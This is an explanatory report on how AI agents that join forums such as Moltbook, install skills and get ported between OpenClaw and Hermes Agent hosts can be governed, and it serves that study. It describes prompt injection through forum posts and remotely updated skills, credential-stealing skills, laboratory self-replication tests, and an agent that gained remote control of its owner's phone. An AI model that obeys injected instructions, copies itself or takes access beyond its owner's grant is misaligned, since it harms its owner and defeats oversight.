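# AI agents that move between platforms and learn new skills: how they can be governed and kept safe

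## What it means for an agent to move and to learn

An AI agent is a large language model together with software that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with a tool and returns the result, and the model plans the next step. Chess engines and self-driving cars run in similar loops, but a language model has general-purpose abilities, so the same agent can book a flight and tidy a spreadsheet. Companies use agents to write code and answer customers. Individuals run them as personal assistants, often with OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025, or with Hermes Agent, a rival that followed in March 2026.

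These agents post on forums and buy from shops that belong to other people, they gain new abilities from strangers' files, and their owners can move them to a different computer. This makes them harder to govern. Someone may test an agent thoroughly in March, and by June it may have the same name and accounts but run under different software, on a different machine and with ten new abilities.

### The parts of an agent

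*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness runs the loop that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the outcomes back in, and it can include checkpoints where a person has to approve a step before it happens. The scaffold is additional software that gives the model its tools, memory and connections to outside services. OpenClaw ships the harness and scaffold as one package, and "harness" can refer to both.

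To predict what a particular agent will do, one must also look at the files it keeps and the keys it holds. OpenClaw stores most of what distinguishes one user's agent from another's as plain text in a folder called the workspace. According to *Agent workspace*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, AGENTS.md contains operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona and its boundaries, USER.md the owner's preferences, and MEMORY.md facts and decisions to keep long term. One subfolder holds daily logs, and another holds the agent's skills, which are packages of instructions that teach it particular jobs. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety study of OpenClaw, reports that the harness feeds such files to the model at every session, and that the agent updates them on its own as it learns from its interactions with people.

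According to the documentation, the tools section of AGENTS.md is only guidance and does not control which tools the agent can use. For example, an instruction in a workspace file to leave a bank account alone does not prevent the agent from accessing it.

OpenClaw stores an agent's credentials (passwords, access tokens and other digital proofs of who the agent is or what it may do) in a separate folder from its workspace, along with its configuration and session records. OpenClaw tells owners in its documentation to keep that folder out of any backup of the workspace. A copy of the workspace therefore contains the agent's character, notes and know-how but, if the owner has been careful, none of its logins.

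The model is usually not on the machine that runs the agent. OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, which is its host, but relies on a model such as Claude or Gemini that runs on its maker's servers. The weights, the billions of numbers set by training that define the model, stay on those servers whatever happens to the owner's computer. An evaluation that names only the model therefore leaves out the harness, the files and the keys. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that once agents can modify their own harnesses, "the model alone no longer identifies the system being evaluated". It proposes treating the harness as a versioned part of the system, with a record of the changes it permits and the changes that actually happen.

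### Visiting, porting and copying

People who speak of agents "migrating" mean quite different things by it.

AI agents often use a platform without moving to it, by exchanging messages with it. Moltbook, for example, is an internet forum for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in January 2026. The OpenClaw agents that use it run on their users' own hardware and join when their users direct them to (Fortune, 2026). According to *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026), the owner sends the agent a link to a file, and the agent follows the file's instructions to register an account and then reads and posts over the network. Because the agent can also open files and send messages on its owner's computer, a post containing a prompt injection (text that an agent wrongly takes as an instruction) can have effects far beyond the forum.

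Porting is a fuller kind of move, in which the owner takes the agent's files to a new host or a different harness and the agent carries on there. The maker of Hermes Agent offers a command that does this for OpenClaw users, and Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw* lists everything it transfers. The command copies the persona file unchanged, merges the long-term memory and daily logs into one memory file, puts the skills in their own folder, and adds the name of the default model to the new program's settings. It transfers API keys, the credentials that let a program use a paid service, only if the owner adds an explicit option. Nous Research's *Import from Other Agents* covers similar imports from Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which programmers use to write software.

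| Part | Where it usually sits | What porting does |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model maker's servers | Nothing; the new harness receives only the model's name |
| Harness | The host | A different program takes over, or a fresh installation of the same one |
| Workspace files | The host, in the workspace | The importer copies most of them and merges some |
| Credentials | The host, outside the workspace | The importer copies them only if the owner asks |

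It is hard to say how much of an agent survives such a move, because there is little evidence. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) follows one agent that was already in use and had a private long-term memory. The agent moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then its harness changed from Codex to Claude Code, and finally its chat channel changed from Slack to Telegram. The recorded hashes of its identity and memory (short fingerprints computed from data, which change when the data change) stayed the same throughout, and 22 old task numbers survived. The researchers did not check whether the agent answered a message sent over Telegram. The matching hashes show that the agent's notes were unchanged, but its behaviour may still have changed, because Codex comes from OpenAI and Claude Code from Anthropic, so a different company's software, and normally a different model, was now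 reading those notes.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) strictly defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, including weights, code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) got models to do this in laboratory tests. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, though it copied the weights of Qwen, an open model, and not its own. Moving is easier for an agent that leaves the weights behind. It can start up on a new server, transfer its keys, policies and memory, and keep calling a model over the network. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect agents that pay their own costs to keep running this way.

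These movements differ in who makes the decision, which matters for governing them. A forum can turn away a visiting agent. An owner can port an agent between their own accounts without anyone else noticing. If an agent copies itself unprompted, no person has decided to make the copy.

### The mobile agents of the 1990s

Software agents that move between computers are older than language models. In the early 1990s, General Magic built Telescript, a programming language for such agents. The devices people carried had little computing power, so a device sent its program to a server, where a "Telescript engine" ran it. A running program could also package its code and current state and move to another engine, where it continued from the point it had reached. A few years later, IBM's Tokyo Research Laboratory built Aglets, which did much the same in Java. General Magic failed as a business, and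 open-source volunteers took over Aglets. Researchers worked for years on the security problems of running strangers' code on one's own server.

Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) survey more than three decades of work on agents and the web in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*. They blame the slow progress more on the agents than on the network. The agents of that era lacked general-purpose reasoning, so they could not do enough to make anyone adopt the complicated standards that were supposed to connect them. In their account, the job of making sense of things belonged first to the platforms where agents met. It moved to the data in the 2000s, when supporters of the Semantic Web hoped to label web pages so that machines could understand them, and now belongs to the model.

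A Telescript agent carried its program with it, and the same code ran at both ends. When someone ports an agent from OpenClaw to Hermes, the agent's text moves and a program already at the destination reads it. A Telescript agent could also do only what its programmer had provided for, whereas today's agents can read a page of ordinary English that somebody posted an hour ago and do what it describes.

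### Agents join, tasks vanish, abilities change

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which several agents affect one another, have long called systems without a fixed membership "open". *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, Męski and Szreter, 2013) calls a system open when an agent can join or leave without any change to the design of the other parts. Openness is a matter of degree in this account, and a system is more open the simpler the smallest transformation that adds or removes an agent. In one of the paper's examples, a controller manages trains that share a tunnel. The controller's description contains a separate "granted" state for every train, so adding a train means editing the controller too, whereas a new agent can join Moltbook just by registering.

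Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, use three kinds of openness from an earlier survey by Adam Eck and others. Agent openness means that agents enter and leave, permanently or temporarily. Task openness means that tasks appear and vanish. Type openness means that agents' capabilities, preferences or goals change. In their simulated wildfire, agent openness occurs when a firefighter leaves to recharge its suppressant, task openness when a new fire starts, and type openness when worn equipment shortens a firefighter's range. Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *PLATO*, call change inside the agent "frame openness".

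An agent that learns a new skill is a case of type openness, because its capabilities change while everything else about it stays the same. Saleh Abadi and Soh observe that such a change alters an agent's "functional identity", and that for the algorithms they study, which must work out how much each agent contributed to a shared result, it resembles one agent leaving and a different one arriving. Their agents learn from rewards in a small simulation, so the comparison with an assistant that reads instruction files is an analogy. Platform operators can have more trouble noticing a new skill than a new agent or a new task. A new agent on a forum has a new account and a new task on a marketplace has a posting, but an agent that learned overnight how to make payments returns under the same account with the same credentials.

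Skills can also shift an agent's preferences. Nothing prevents someone from writing a hotel-booking skill that puts one particular chain first. Existing research is less helpful here. The method in *PLATO* handles changing sets of agents and tasks, and Saleh Abadi and colleagues leave frame openness for future work.

### How an agent gains a skill

In an assistant like OpenClaw, a tool is an action the harness can execute, such as running a command or sending an email. A skill describes a sequence of tool calls that together do something new. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), skills generally cannot execute by themselves, but they may bring third-party programs onto the owner's computer. Anthropic, which devised the skill format, compares writing a skill to "putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire" in *Equipping agents for the real world with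 Agent Skills* (2025). In December 2025 it published the format as an open standard so that people could use the same skill on different platforms.

The standard asks for little. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder that contains at least one file, SKILL.md, with a short header and then instructions in ordinary prose. An invented one might look like this:

```
---
name: rail-refunds
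description: Claims refunds for late trains. Use when the user mentions a delayed or cancelled train.
license: MIT
allowed-tools: Read Bash(python:*)
metadata:
  author: example-author
  version: "1.0"
---
1. Find the ticket in the user's email and note the booking number.
2. Look up when the train actually arrived.
3. If it was more than 60 minutes late, run scripts/claim.py.
4. Show the user the finished claim before sending it.
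```

Only the name and description are required. The allowed-tools line lists tools that the skill may use with advance approval, but it is experimental and support varies between harnesses. The author can write anything below the header, and subfolders may add programs, reference documents and templates. The standard comes with a program that checks whether the header is valid and the name follows the rules, but it does not check what the instructions would make an agent do.

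The harness loads a skill in stages. At startup the model receives the name and description of every installed skill, at about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a task seems to fit a skill, the model reads its whole SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files only if it needs them. This greatly reduces how much the model has to read. Anthropic mentions as an advantage that Claude can run a bundled script without first reading it, but this also means that a script may run on the owner's computer when neither the owner nor the model has ever looked at its code.

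The simplest way for an agent to get a skill is for somebody to install one, usually from a skill registry. These registries are public catalogues such as skills.sh and ClawHub, where OpenClaw users share their skills. An installed skill is a file with a publisher, and others can inspect it before it reaches the next agent.

An agent can also write its own skills. Anthropic advises users to ask Claude, as they work on a task together, to turn its successful approach and common mistakes into a skill. Hermes Agent is built to convert procedures that worked into reusable skills and revise them after later experience, according to *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems. The survey treats it as an unsolved problem to determine which experiences should change how an agent works, and how to validate, version and reverse those changes.

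An agent can also take up instructions from others. The file through which an agent joins Moltbook is itself a skill, and one of its instructions is to add a regular task of fetching a page from moltbook.com every four hours or more and following it. Willison remarked that one had better hope the site's owner never abuses this and nobody breaks into the site. ClawHub's automatic scan marked a Moltbook skill as suspicious for a similar reason, since whoever controls the remote pages can change what agents do after they have installed the skill. Agents also pass things on more casually. In a section of the forum for things learned that day, one agent described how it had come to control its owner's Android phone remotely and linked to a setup guide. Another agent that followed the guide would have gained an ability with no registry entry or version number.

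### An invented travel-booking agent

In this hypothetical example, Marta organises the tours of an amateur choir, and since March an OpenClaw agent on her computer has booked the trains and hotels. It can read the choir's email and calendar, and it pays with a card limited to 2,000 euros a month. Marta tested it on small trips for a week before she trusted it with the card.

In April she has the agent join a forum where agents trade travel tips. By the end of May it has installed ten skills. Seven come from a public registry, including one for comparing hotel prices and one for claiming refunds on late trains. It wrote two itself, after struggling with group reservations on night trains. The tenth comes from another agent's post on the forum and includes an instruction to visit a certain web page every morning for the latest advice on fares.

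In June Marta's computer fails, and she moves the agent to Hermes Agent on a rented cloud server. The importer brings over the persona, memory and skills, and she chooses to import the API keys too because she wants everything working by Monday. The agent still uses the model she tried out in March and has the same name, email address and card.

### Who can oversee it, and how far they reach

Marta is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. She can open every file, cancel the card and switch off the server, and only she can compare the agent in June with the agent in March, though she may never read through its ten skill folders.

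The forum's operator runs a platform, which is any service on which agents act or meet. It can see an agent's posts, close its account, and require some proof that it has an owner, as Moltbook does by having owners post a public message to claim their agents. It cannot see the agent's workspace. The operator of the skill registry can scan the seven skills that came from its catalogue, as ClawHub does, and withdraw one that turns out to be harmful, but the other three came from elsewhere. A public authority ordinarily sees none of this directly. It can place duties on the other parties, investigate after something has gone wrong, or pay for groundwork, as the Australian industry department did with the Gradient Institute's report. The company that supplies the model also has some influence. Where an organisation uses a vendor's agent or model, Reid and colleagues count the two as jointly deploying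 one agent, which groups the vendor with the principal.

How much any of these parties can achieve depends on whose agents are interacting. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys all the agents. A firm that runs its own claims-processing agents, for example, can impose any rules it likes on the whole system, and it trusts each agent because it knows where the agent came from.

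Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and accept a common set of rules. Each organisation controls only its own agents, which can make mistakes harder to reverse. In the report's example, a buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During a negotiation lasting several days, the buyer realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the corrected figure. The buyer could have undone the transaction if both agents had belonged to it, but instead it has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

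Open environments have no common authority, so Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any counterparty (an agent or service outside the principal's control) may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. An organisation can limit its own agent to a few tools and fixed procedures, or it can keep the agent general and rely on voluntary standards and shared services that vouch for identity and reputation, though Reid and colleagues judge those services largely immature. They also write that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there. This is slightly at odds with their caution elsewhere that a company that built its system for human customers may find that a customer has sent an agent, which makes an agent that nobody at the company governs part of the system.

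Marta's agent crosses these boundaries several times a day. When it sorts the choir's email, it answers only to her. When it pays through a booking marketplace, the marketplace's rules apply to both sides. The forum is harder to place, but it seems closer to the open tier than the federated one. It has an operator and presumably terms of use, but the operator cannot tell who is behind an account, so it does little to mediate trust. The tiers also fit companies better than an amateur choir, because Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents in any interaction. They do not directly analyse dealings between consumers' own agents, which make up much of the activity in a forum full of personal assistants.

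## How much agents already travel and learn from one another

Overseeing travelling agents requires knowing how many there are, where they go and who sent them, but outsiders have to infer most of this. Much of the evidence comes from Moltbook, because its posts are public and researchers began downloading them within days of its launch in late January 2026.

### Counting the agents

Moltbook soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company found the site's database open to anyone on the internet, and that its records listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register accounts and could not tell an AI agent from a person with a script. Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* reports that the security researcher Gal Nagli said he had registered 500,000 accounts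 with a single OpenClaw agent. If so, he created about a third of the site's accounts, and the average of 88 is a poor guide to the typical owner, who may well have had one agent.

Moltbook's registration count kept climbing after the excitement had passed. Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the site, and the founders joined Meta's AI research division, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. By 1 October the site reported 2.92 million agents but listed only 7.3 percent of them as verified and linked to a person, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

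*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) combines three downloads of the forum, covering almost five months, to count active accounts. Of the 181,585 accounts that had written something, only 30,076 kept to a regular schedule and had written at least ten posts or comments.

| What the figure counts | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 1.5 million | End of January 2026 | Wiz |
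| Human owners on record | About 17,000 | End of January 2026 | Wiz |
| Accounts that posted or commented | 181,585 | 27 January to 15 June | Lai and colleagues |
| Accounts active on a regular schedule | 30,076 | 27 January to 15 June | Lai and colleagues |
| Registered agents | 2.92 million | 1 October | Exame |
| Agents verified and linked to a person | 214,000 | 1 October | Exame |

A few accounts now write most of the forum's posts. Exame sampled 24,538 posts at four fixed times a day and found that the ten busiest accounts wrote 52 percent of those from June to September, up from 6 percent in the forum's first, viral phase. One account averaged 410 posts a day, although the public limit is one every 30 minutes. Exame could not establish whether the site had exempted the account or stopped enforcing the limit. Posts about consciousness fell from 5.4 to 1.1 percent of the sample, while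 posts about how to build agents rose from 15.7 to 27.6 percent. The sharpest change came in June, three months after Meta bought the forum, so Exame does not attribute it to the purchase.

The number of posts counted on Moltbook for a given day depends on when researchers collected the data. For 9 February, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, count 57,113 posts, nearly nine tenths of which the site later deleted. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, count 356,389 posts on the same day for one cryptocurrency-minting scheme alone. Chen, Guan and colleagues made their first download on 9 February itself and their second a week later, after the deletions, which probably explains much of the gap. Any average per post or per agent on Moltbook therefore depends heavily on how much spam the researchers captured.

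### Who decides what the agents write

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents debated their own consciousness, founded a lobster-themed religion and declared humanity obsolete. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to find out whether agents had come up with this themselves. Li's method relies on OpenClaw's heartbeat, a scheduler that wakes the agent at set intervals to work through a checklist. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while one told to post by a person may do so at any time.

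Li measured how regularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their mean, a ratio called the coefficient of variation. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 21 hours scores about 1.4. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the forum's first two weeks, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this measure and 54.8 percent were human-influenced. Li also traced six viral phenomena back to the accounts that started them, and none had begun with a clearly autonomous agent.

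The security breach allowed a check on this. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall, as one would expect if attentive people were running the irregular accounts. Two other checks gave less support, since timing was not significantly related to the content of the posts, such as promotional language, or to the owners' profiles. Li concludes that these signals capture different kinds of human involvement, but the lack of a relationship may also mean that the timing measure is noisy.

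Regular timing is also weak evidence that an agent is making its own choices. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers put their own agents on Moltbook and had a scheduler wake them every 20 minutes for a week. In each session the agents followed a seven-step routine the researchers had written. A timing test could easily mistake such agents for autonomous ones. It could also wrongly class an autonomous agent as not autonomous if the agent runs on a laptop that its owner closes at unpredictable hours.

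Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 agent owners and surveyed 53. Of those surveyed, 94 percent had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds did so at least weekly. One man had set his agent to write about food affordability, noticed that it was "always responding to the same stuff", and added finance to its topics. Another said he did not much care what his agent wrote as long as it earned upvotes and nobody flagged it as spam. The survey probably overstates how closely the average owner pays attention, because it covered only owners of relatively distinctive agents whom the researchers could find through X, and fewer than one in five of those invited gave a usable answer.

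A person decides that the agent will join and writes its persona, a timer sets when it looks at the forum, and the model composes the text. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) calls this "delegated agency". This division is sometimes visible in the comments themselves. Exame found 651 that contained what looked like leaked instructions or drafts, such as a note that the user wanted a short and genuine comment. For an overseer, this means that although agents visit the forum in large numbers, an owner has usually arranged the visit.

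### Whether agents learn from one another

Chen and colleagues treated Moltbook as an informal learning community, comparable to the forums where programmers help each other, and analysed 231,080 posts and 1.55 million comments from its first three weeks. They found that 93 percent of the comments responded independently to a post rather than continuing a conversation. Agents made about nine statements for every question, whereas human learning communities tend to rely on questions. The average number of comments per post fell from 31.7 in the first eleven days to 8.3 in the next three and 1.7 in the following week, when more than half of the posts drew none. Removing the spam did not reverse the decline.

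Other datasets show much the same pattern. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a sparse network with a few prominent hubs and little reciprocity as early as the fifth day. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days. They report that 91.4 percent of authors never returned to their own threads and that 3.3 percent of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. Their crawler missed some deeply nested replies, so real conversations may run a little deeper.

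Still, people learn a great deal from forums where they never reply, and perhaps agents do too. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this more directly in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* They converted each post into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to measure how similar posts were. In one test, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the most net upvotes and the three with the fewest, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the popular ones. They then shuffled the scores to see what chance would produce, and the results were almost identical. In another test, they compared an agent's twenty posts before it commented on a post with its twenty posts after. Its writing moved no closer to that post than to random posts from the same day.

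Feng and colleagues disagree in part. They found that agents, particularly popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post, and that their posts then drifted away from their stated personas. Upvotes may not explain the increase in posting. If an agent's most upvoted post tended to come early, when the forum was busiest, most of its posts would come later anyway. The drift is small, and posts had little connection to personas to begin with. Only 5.83 percent of posts matched their author's persona more closely than a threshold that 5 percent of random pairings exceed. The two papers also measure different things, since an agent could post more often after praise without changing what it writes about.

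Over a longer period, the agents' writing did become less varied. Lai and colleagues measured the variety of each agent's weekly output on a scale where 0 means identical texts and about 0.89 is typical of two unrelated Reddit posts. Reddit users averaged 0.79 and agents 0.49, and the agents' variety fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks. The agents also grew slightly more like one another, though this result was less certain. These changes don't show that agents learn from each other, because many run on similar models and follow the same instruction file, which could make them alike without any contact. There is also little sign of local dialects. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) tracked the 50 most common words in each of 20 Moltbook communities, and word use did not persist by a statistically significant margin in any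 of them.

The clearest influence on Moltbook's agents is the checklist they fetch from the site, which by March they did every 30 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files to identify six changes and compared behaviour before and after each one. Hard limits, such as a cap on posting, had an immediate effect, and a redesign of the checklist on about 1 March halved the number of daily posts. Agents ignored gentler advice, such as to upvote good posts, until the site made it an explicit step. No group of agents stayed on the old instructions for comparison, but behaviour changed abruptly enough to make the new instructions a plausible cause. Some of the community's apparent loss of interest may therefore be due to the operator editing these files.

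### Posts that tell other agents what to do

Agents publish many posts that others could act on. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) scored 39,026 posts by 14,490 agents for imperative wording and command-like expressions, and found at least some in 18.4 percent. The measure is broad enough that it could include a harmless tip on organising notes.

10a Labs reports a very similar figure, but it measures something different. A language model classed 18.28 percent of 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these posts were manipulative rhetoric, the category on which the model and the human reviewers disagreed most often. Explicitly malicious posts, including attempts to steal credentials or get agents to install untrusted skills, made up 1.48 percent of the total, or 3,378 posts in 17 days.

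Neither study observed whether any agent did what a post told it to do. All the Moltbook research has this gap, which limits the negative results as much as the alarming ones. For a post to have a lasting effect on what an agent can do, the agent normally has to save something in its workspace, such as a new skill or a line in its memory file, and researchers who download the forum cannot see those files. If an agent learned from a stranger's post how to control a phone but went on writing about philosophy as before, the tests by Li, Li and Zhou would record no influence. Those tests also need long runs of posts, while Feng and colleagues found an average of only seven per agent.

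The evidence on whether agents teach each other skills is weak either way. A better study would ask a sample of owners for copies of their agents' skill folders before and after the agents spent some weeks on a forum, and trace each new skill to its source.

### Installing and building tools

Installing skills that someone else has published is easier to document, because public catalogues keep records. One Moltbook post from the forum's first eleven days mentions a scan of all 286 skills then on ClawHub, which found one that stole credentials. Chen and colleagues put the catalogue at more than 3,000 in February. If both figures are right, it grew about tenfold within weeks. Catalogue size is only a rough guide to what agents learn, though. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, describes a life cycle in which an agent acquires a skill, selects it for a task and perhaps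 revises it afterwards. A catalogue entry doesn't show that any of these steps has happened.

The broadest count is of tools, not skills. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, covers 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Small programs called MCP servers each offer agents one or more of these tools, for example to read a calendar or send a payment. In its summary of the study, which has the same title, the institute reports that over about a year the number of published tools rose from around 5,000 to 177,000, and downloads from 80,000 to 14 million. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, grew from 27 to 65 percent of use between November 2024 and February 2026. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 46 to more than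 1,200 in the year to January 2026.

Download figures are also an imperfect measure of use, because Stein could not observe whether anyone's agent called a tool after downloading it. Automated systems download software packages too, sometimes many times over. Even so, growth this large is hard to explain unless people routinely give agents tools written by strangers.

AI also increasingly helps write those abilities. Stein detected signs of AI assistance in 6 percent of the MCP servers created in January 2025 and in 62 percent of those created in February 2026. Over the whole period, AI-assisted servers made up 28 percent of the total and contained 36 percent of the tools. In 69 percent of the AI-assisted servers, the assistant was Claude Code. These figures do not show that agents are extending themselves, because a server counts as AI-assisted whether a programmer asked Claude Code to build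 it or an agent built it unprompted. Stein treats tools that AI both conceives and builds as a future possibility. But writing a tool already takes little human time, so there will be far more tools to check.

### Porting

Porting leaves the least trace because neither forums nor skill registries record it. The available evidence suggests that owners start it, since the importers for Hermes Agent are commands that a person runs and the self-copying tests by Air and colleagues took place in a laboratory.

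Moltbook's shutdown also suggests how much agents still depend on their owners for access to platforms. When the site reset its logins, reconnecting an agent took little work, but a person had to do it. Of the accounts that Ning Li had classed as autonomous before the shutdown, 75.4 percent did not reappear during the rest of the study. Some owners may not have noticed the outage, and others may have lost interest.

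## Moving an agent to a new host

Porting leaves so little trace that the owner is usually the only person who can check it. A careful owner lists what to move, removes the secrets, and decides what the agent may do on the new host. After transferring the files and testing the result, the owner authorizes only one copy to continue and shuts down the other. The import tools for OpenClaw and Hermes Agent automate the transfer and much of the listing but leave most of the remaining decisions to the owner.

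### Listing what moves

The simplest move keeps the same harness. In OpenClaw's *Migration guide*, the owner stops the program on the old machine, makes a backup archive, restores it to a separate folder on the new machine, and then puts the files in place. The owner stops the program first because a copy taken while it is writing to its database may be inconsistent. The archive contains the workspace, the conversation history, the API keys and the agent's WhatsApp login. Anyone who obtains it can also get into the agent's accounts, so OpenClaw advises owners to encrypt it.

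Changing harness is harder because two programs rarely organise their settings in the same way. The Hermes importer shows a preview of what it would bring over from OpenClaw, and by default it saves a snapshot of the Hermes folder before writing anything. If an incoming file clashes with one already there, the importer stops unless the owner has set it to overwrite. If two skills have the same name, it keeps the Hermes one by default, but the owner can choose to replace it or keep both. OpenClaw's importer, which brings settings over from Hermes, also shows a preview, makes a backup and stops if there are conflicts.

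An import can finish without errors and still change how the agent behaves. According to Nous Research, the Hermes importer copies AGENTS.md, the file of operating instructions, only if the owner names a destination folder. An instruction to ask before buying non-refundable tickets could therefore be left behind without anyone noticing. The importer also archives scheduled jobs, plugins and the heartbeat checklist, which the owner has to rebuild by hand.

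Some settings transfer only approximately. A time limit on a task becomes a limit on the number of turns, at one turn for every ten seconds, up to 200. An approval setting of "auto" in OpenClaw becomes "off" in Hermes, which disables nearly all approval prompts. OpenClaw's importer handles a comparable case more safely. If a Hermes filter blocks certain tools on an MCP server and OpenClaw has no equivalent filter, the importer copies the server but leaves it disabled until the owner writes a new filter.

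### Taking out the secrets

Hermes normally copies API keys from OpenClaw only on request. On a fresh installation, however, the setup program looks for an OpenClaw folder and offers to import the owner's setup. According to Nous Research, if the owner accepts, the program requests the keys itself and imports them along with the access tokens for messaging accounts. The owner still sees a preview, but many people will click through it without reading it.

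OpenClaw has also become more relaxed about importing credentials. An earlier version of its page on importing from Hermes said that secrets were never imported by default. According to the current page, *Migrating from Hermes*, an interactive import asks about credentials with "yes" already selected, and only unattended imports leave them out unless the owner requests them. Both projects presumably want new users to have a working agent within minutes, and an agent without keys cannot do much.

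Copying a key to a new host leaves a working key on the old one, and the service that accepts the key usually can't tell which copy is calling. Issuing a new key for the new host and canceling the old one is safer, and it also shows the owner which services the agent could reach. OpenClaw warns against letting two programs share a refresh grant, a long-lasting login that a program exchanges for short-term ones, and advises signing in again on one of them.

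An agent's notes can also contain secrets. When Hermes imports from an assistant called Grok Bot, it blanks out text that looks like an access token, but Nous Research's guide to OpenClaw imports mentions no such step. If an agent once wrote a hotel account's password into its memory file, the password will probably be copied with the file.

### Approvals that belong to the old host

Whether a permission is safe depends on where the agent uses it. Suppose an owner runs an agent in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files, and the container holds only scratch work. The agent asks to delete a folder and the owner chooses "always allow", which is harmless there. If the owner then moves the agent to a laptop and runs it without a container, the same approval may let it delete the family photographs.

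When an agent moves from OpenClaw to Hermes, the importer merges OpenClaw's list of pre-approved commands into Hermes's permanent list. According to Nous Research's *Security*, choosing "always" also saves a command pattern to this list, and Hermes silently approves matching commands in every later session. Some entries apply even to scheduled jobs that the owner has set to refuse dangerous commands.

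An "always" approval is narrower in OpenClaw than in Hermes. OpenClaw's *Approvals* describes approvals that are stored separately for each host and tied to the command's exact arguments and the folder where the agent ran it. A Hermes entry can be an exact command, a wildcard pattern or a whole category of dangerous commands, and none of these is tied to a folder, so an approval may become broader in the move. It is also unclear how much of the list transfers, because OpenClaw now stores approvals in a database, whereas the Hermes guide names a separate file as the importer's source. An owner who wants to be sure can start with an empty list and approve commands again as they come up.

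An owner moving an agent out of a container may also underestimate its risks. Hermes skips its checks for dangerous commands inside Docker and several similar containers, because the container already protects the host. An agent may run there for months without asking anyone for approval, and its owner may conclude that it never does anything risky. The container also does little to protect things outside the machine, so an agent with a payment card can overspend just as easily from inside one.

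OpenClaw and Hermes handle Claude Code's permissions differently. OpenClaw's *Migrate* puts them in a report for the owner to review, along with hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. Hermes converts Claude Code's rules for shell commands into its own lists of allowed and forbidden commands. It seems sensible to carry over the prohibitions, since at worst they block something useful, and to ask the owner again about the permissions. OpenClaw is less cautious when it imports Codex plugins, because it writes a setting that allows them to take destructive actions.

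### Harmful agents and harmful hosts

Researchers studied the risks of moving an agent to a new host long before language models. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examined programs that move between computers while running, as Telescript agents did. Such a program might harm its new host, for example by reading private files, or the host might harm the program by reading or altering it. NIST withdrew the report in 2018 because computing environments had become much more complex, but both dangers remain.

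A host can defend itself well against a harmful agent because it runs the agent's program and can confine it to a container, cut off its network access or stop it. An agent has no comparable defence against its host, because a computer must be able to read instructions to carry them out. Yee (1997), in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents*, pointed out that with standard methods a malicious server can see an agent's entire internal state, so the agent cannot keep a cryptographic key secret. Most researchers at the time were working on how to protect the server. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle, who surveyed whether mobile agents could make secure payments on untrusted machines, judged the untrusted host to be the hardest problem.

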